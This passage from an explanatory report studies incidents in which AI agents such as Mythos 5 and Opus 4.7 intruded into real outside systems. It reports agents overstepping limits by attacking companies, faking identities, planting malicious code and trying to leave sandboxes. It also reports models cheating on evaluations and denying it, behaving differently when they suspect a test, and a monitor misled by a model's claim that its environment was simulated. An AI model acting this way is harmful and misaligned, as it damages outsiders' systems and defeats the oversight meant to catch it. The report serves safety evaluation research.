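The count of seven also depends on Anthropic's ability to recognize an intrusion in a transcript. In the widest search, a Claude model reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It found all four known cases again, but a reviewer that caught only half of such cases would still find all four 6% of the time. A different Anthropic monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package case, because the monitor accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. An AI reviewer can therefore undercount failures in which the agent has wrongly concluded that it is doing no harm.

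### What earlier tests had indicated

Anthropic acknowledges that its testing before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, although the company had seen milder misbehavior of the same kinds. In one business simulation, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. Another model, Mythos Preview, had recklessly searched a computer for user credentials.

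One set of scores did give a weak warning. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practiced on tasks designed to teach a model to respect limits, such as an impossible task in which it earned a reward only for giving up. The version without this practice did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment evaluations, but the difference was too small to settle the choice because it was within the variation that the company had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behavior.

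In AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos Preview continued an act of sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share this tendency. Opus 4.7 later attacked a real company in four runs. These results are compatible, because a model that does not sabotage its developer's work can still be careless about whose systems it enters. AISI had cautioned that it tested only a limited number of scenarios.

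Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits. A few runs of such an exercise might have been enough to reveal the overstepping. For Mythos 5, the choice of situations mattered much more than the number of runs. If the model oversteps in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's exercise, ten independent runs have a 90% chance of showing it at least once. At a rate of 1 in 23,500, a thousand runs from Anthropic's general mix of hacking tests have a 96% chance of showing no overstepping.

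Cheating may have been an earlier warning. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models cheated in all of its capability evaluations, for example by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of solving it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published days before AISI's incident, reports that all five models tested on hacking tasks cheated and that most did not admit it when asked. If every model cheats, cheating alone cannot identify the most dangerous one, though differences in how often they cheat might.

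An experiment by Anthropic provides some evidence that cheating and intrusions share a cause. Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in conditions that encouraged cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs (interval about 26% to 52%). Learning to cheat can therefore make a model more likely to break into other systems. The experiment does not establish that the amount of cheating in ordinary tests predicts intrusions. That would require comparing the two across many models.

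### Tests designed after the intrusions

Anthropic also designed tests to look for the behavior it had missed. In the first, the model faced a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits, onto a simulated internet. Another AI system ran the simulation and tried to draw out bad behavior. Researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious code, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. In the second test, the model had an ordinary programming job that it could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, an isolated space that limits what an agent can reach.

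| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |

The hacking figures come from 150 runs. Mythos 5 did far worse than the others on that exercise, which fits its record in the real incidents. But the models rank very differently on the two tests. For example, Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of its hacking runs. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between the two columns is zero. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −.7 and .7, and Anthropic has reservations about the exact order of its models. Still, a company that had run only one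 of these tests could not have used it to predict the results of the other.

A test of the suspected cause, biased reasoning, would not have singled out Mythos 5 either. Anthropic ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, better than Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, which averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Yet the three Opus models took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise.

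The 82% is not a forecast for ordinary use. To get one, we would need three more numbers:

harmful runs = runs × share with such conditions × chance of harm under them × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose people run an agent a million times a day, and 1 run in 100,000 involves an impossible task with unclear limits. At their test rates and without safeguards, Mythos 5 would cause severe harm about eight times a day and Mythos 5.1 about three times. If only 1 run in 10 million met these conditions, Mythos 5 would cause severe harm once every 12 days and Mythos 5.1 once every 30 days. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions arise. It also thinks its test rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the system running the simulation tries to draw out bad behavior.

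Safeguards would also matter, but their effect would vary by case. A filter that Anthropic offers with its coding agent would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the package case but only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise.

Comparing the two models' rates is more useful than either rate alone. If customers would give both models the same work, the unknown share of dangerous conditions is the same for both and cancels out. The tests are therefore some evidence that Mythos 5.1 is safer than Mythos 5, but very little evidence of how many harmful runs to expect.

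### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it thinks it is in a test may behave worse in use. It has to guess which situation it is in from clues, such as an oddly convenient file or a customer who writes like a language model.

In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on an AISI study. The study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), treats this as a growing problem for anyone overseeing AI agents.

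Anthropic's own figure for the same model is much lower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found evaluation awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The two figures come from different tests and use different measures. AISI's figure counts runs in which the model considered at all whether it was being tested. Anthropic's counts transcripts in which evidence from inside the model suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this influence an important choice. Neither figure shows whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. cheema criticizes Anthropic for reporting little about this, arguing that a model that behaves the same way in and out of tests would be trustworthy even if it always recognized them.

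In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment that gave two models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

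The older model cheated 1.7 times as often as the newer one without the line, and more than seven times as often with it. A tester who made the purpose of the test obvious would greatly overstate the improvement. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with real flaws that nobody had planted as a trap, so its low cheating rate in obvious traps may partly reflect skill at spotting them.

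In the intrusions, suspicion of a test had the opposite effect. Mythos 5 treated real systems as simulated and used this to justify attacking them. In Anthropic's later hacking exercise, every severely harmful run included a statement that the situation was fake. A model may behave better if it thinks it is being graded, and worse if it concludes that nobody can be hurt. Evaluators therefore cannot correct a score for evaluation awareness with a fixed margin, because they do not know whether the awareness made the model's behavior better or worse.

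This also makes harmful behavior in a simulation hard to interpret, because a model that calls its surroundings fake is correct. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators still treat such behavior as important evidence. In simulated versions of AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

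XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less likely than Mythos 5 to take severely harmful actions even when they had concluded that the environment was fake, which favors the training explanation. But a model could have suspected that the exercise was a test of its conduct without writing this down.

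### Replaying real use

The nearest equivalent to recorded driving is to replay what agents and users have actually done. OpenAI's replays of real conversations forecast common kinds of misbehavior fairly well, but they would probably not have predicted these intrusions, because ordinary conversations seldom contain an impossible hacking task with an accidental internet connection. A replay that did include such a task would also have to run long enough. In the Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model worked on its intended target for about 1,800 actions before it found the real company, so a replay that stopped after 1,000 would have missed the intrusion.

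Anthropic's researchers started their replays much closer to the harmful act. They put nine models at the points in three transcripts where the original model was about to act harmfully, much as Waymo's engineers put their software into reconstructions of fatal crashes. Opus 5 avoided the harmful action every time in Mythos 5's transcript, about half the time in Opus 4.7's, and almost never in the internal research model's. Its average of about 50% would be a poor guide to its behavior in the Mythos 5 and research model transcripts.

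Each of these replays covered only one turn and began with another model's actions already in the record. A more careful model might never have reached that point, while one that would normally refuse might continue because the earlier steps appear to be its own. Anthropic therefore does not treat the results as reliable estimates of how often its newer models would attack.

The two kinds of replay could supply different parts of a forecast. A large sample of real runs can show how often agents face impossible tasks with unclear limits, and replays from a decision point can show what they do next. If agents face such tasks in 1 run in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 recorded runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example.
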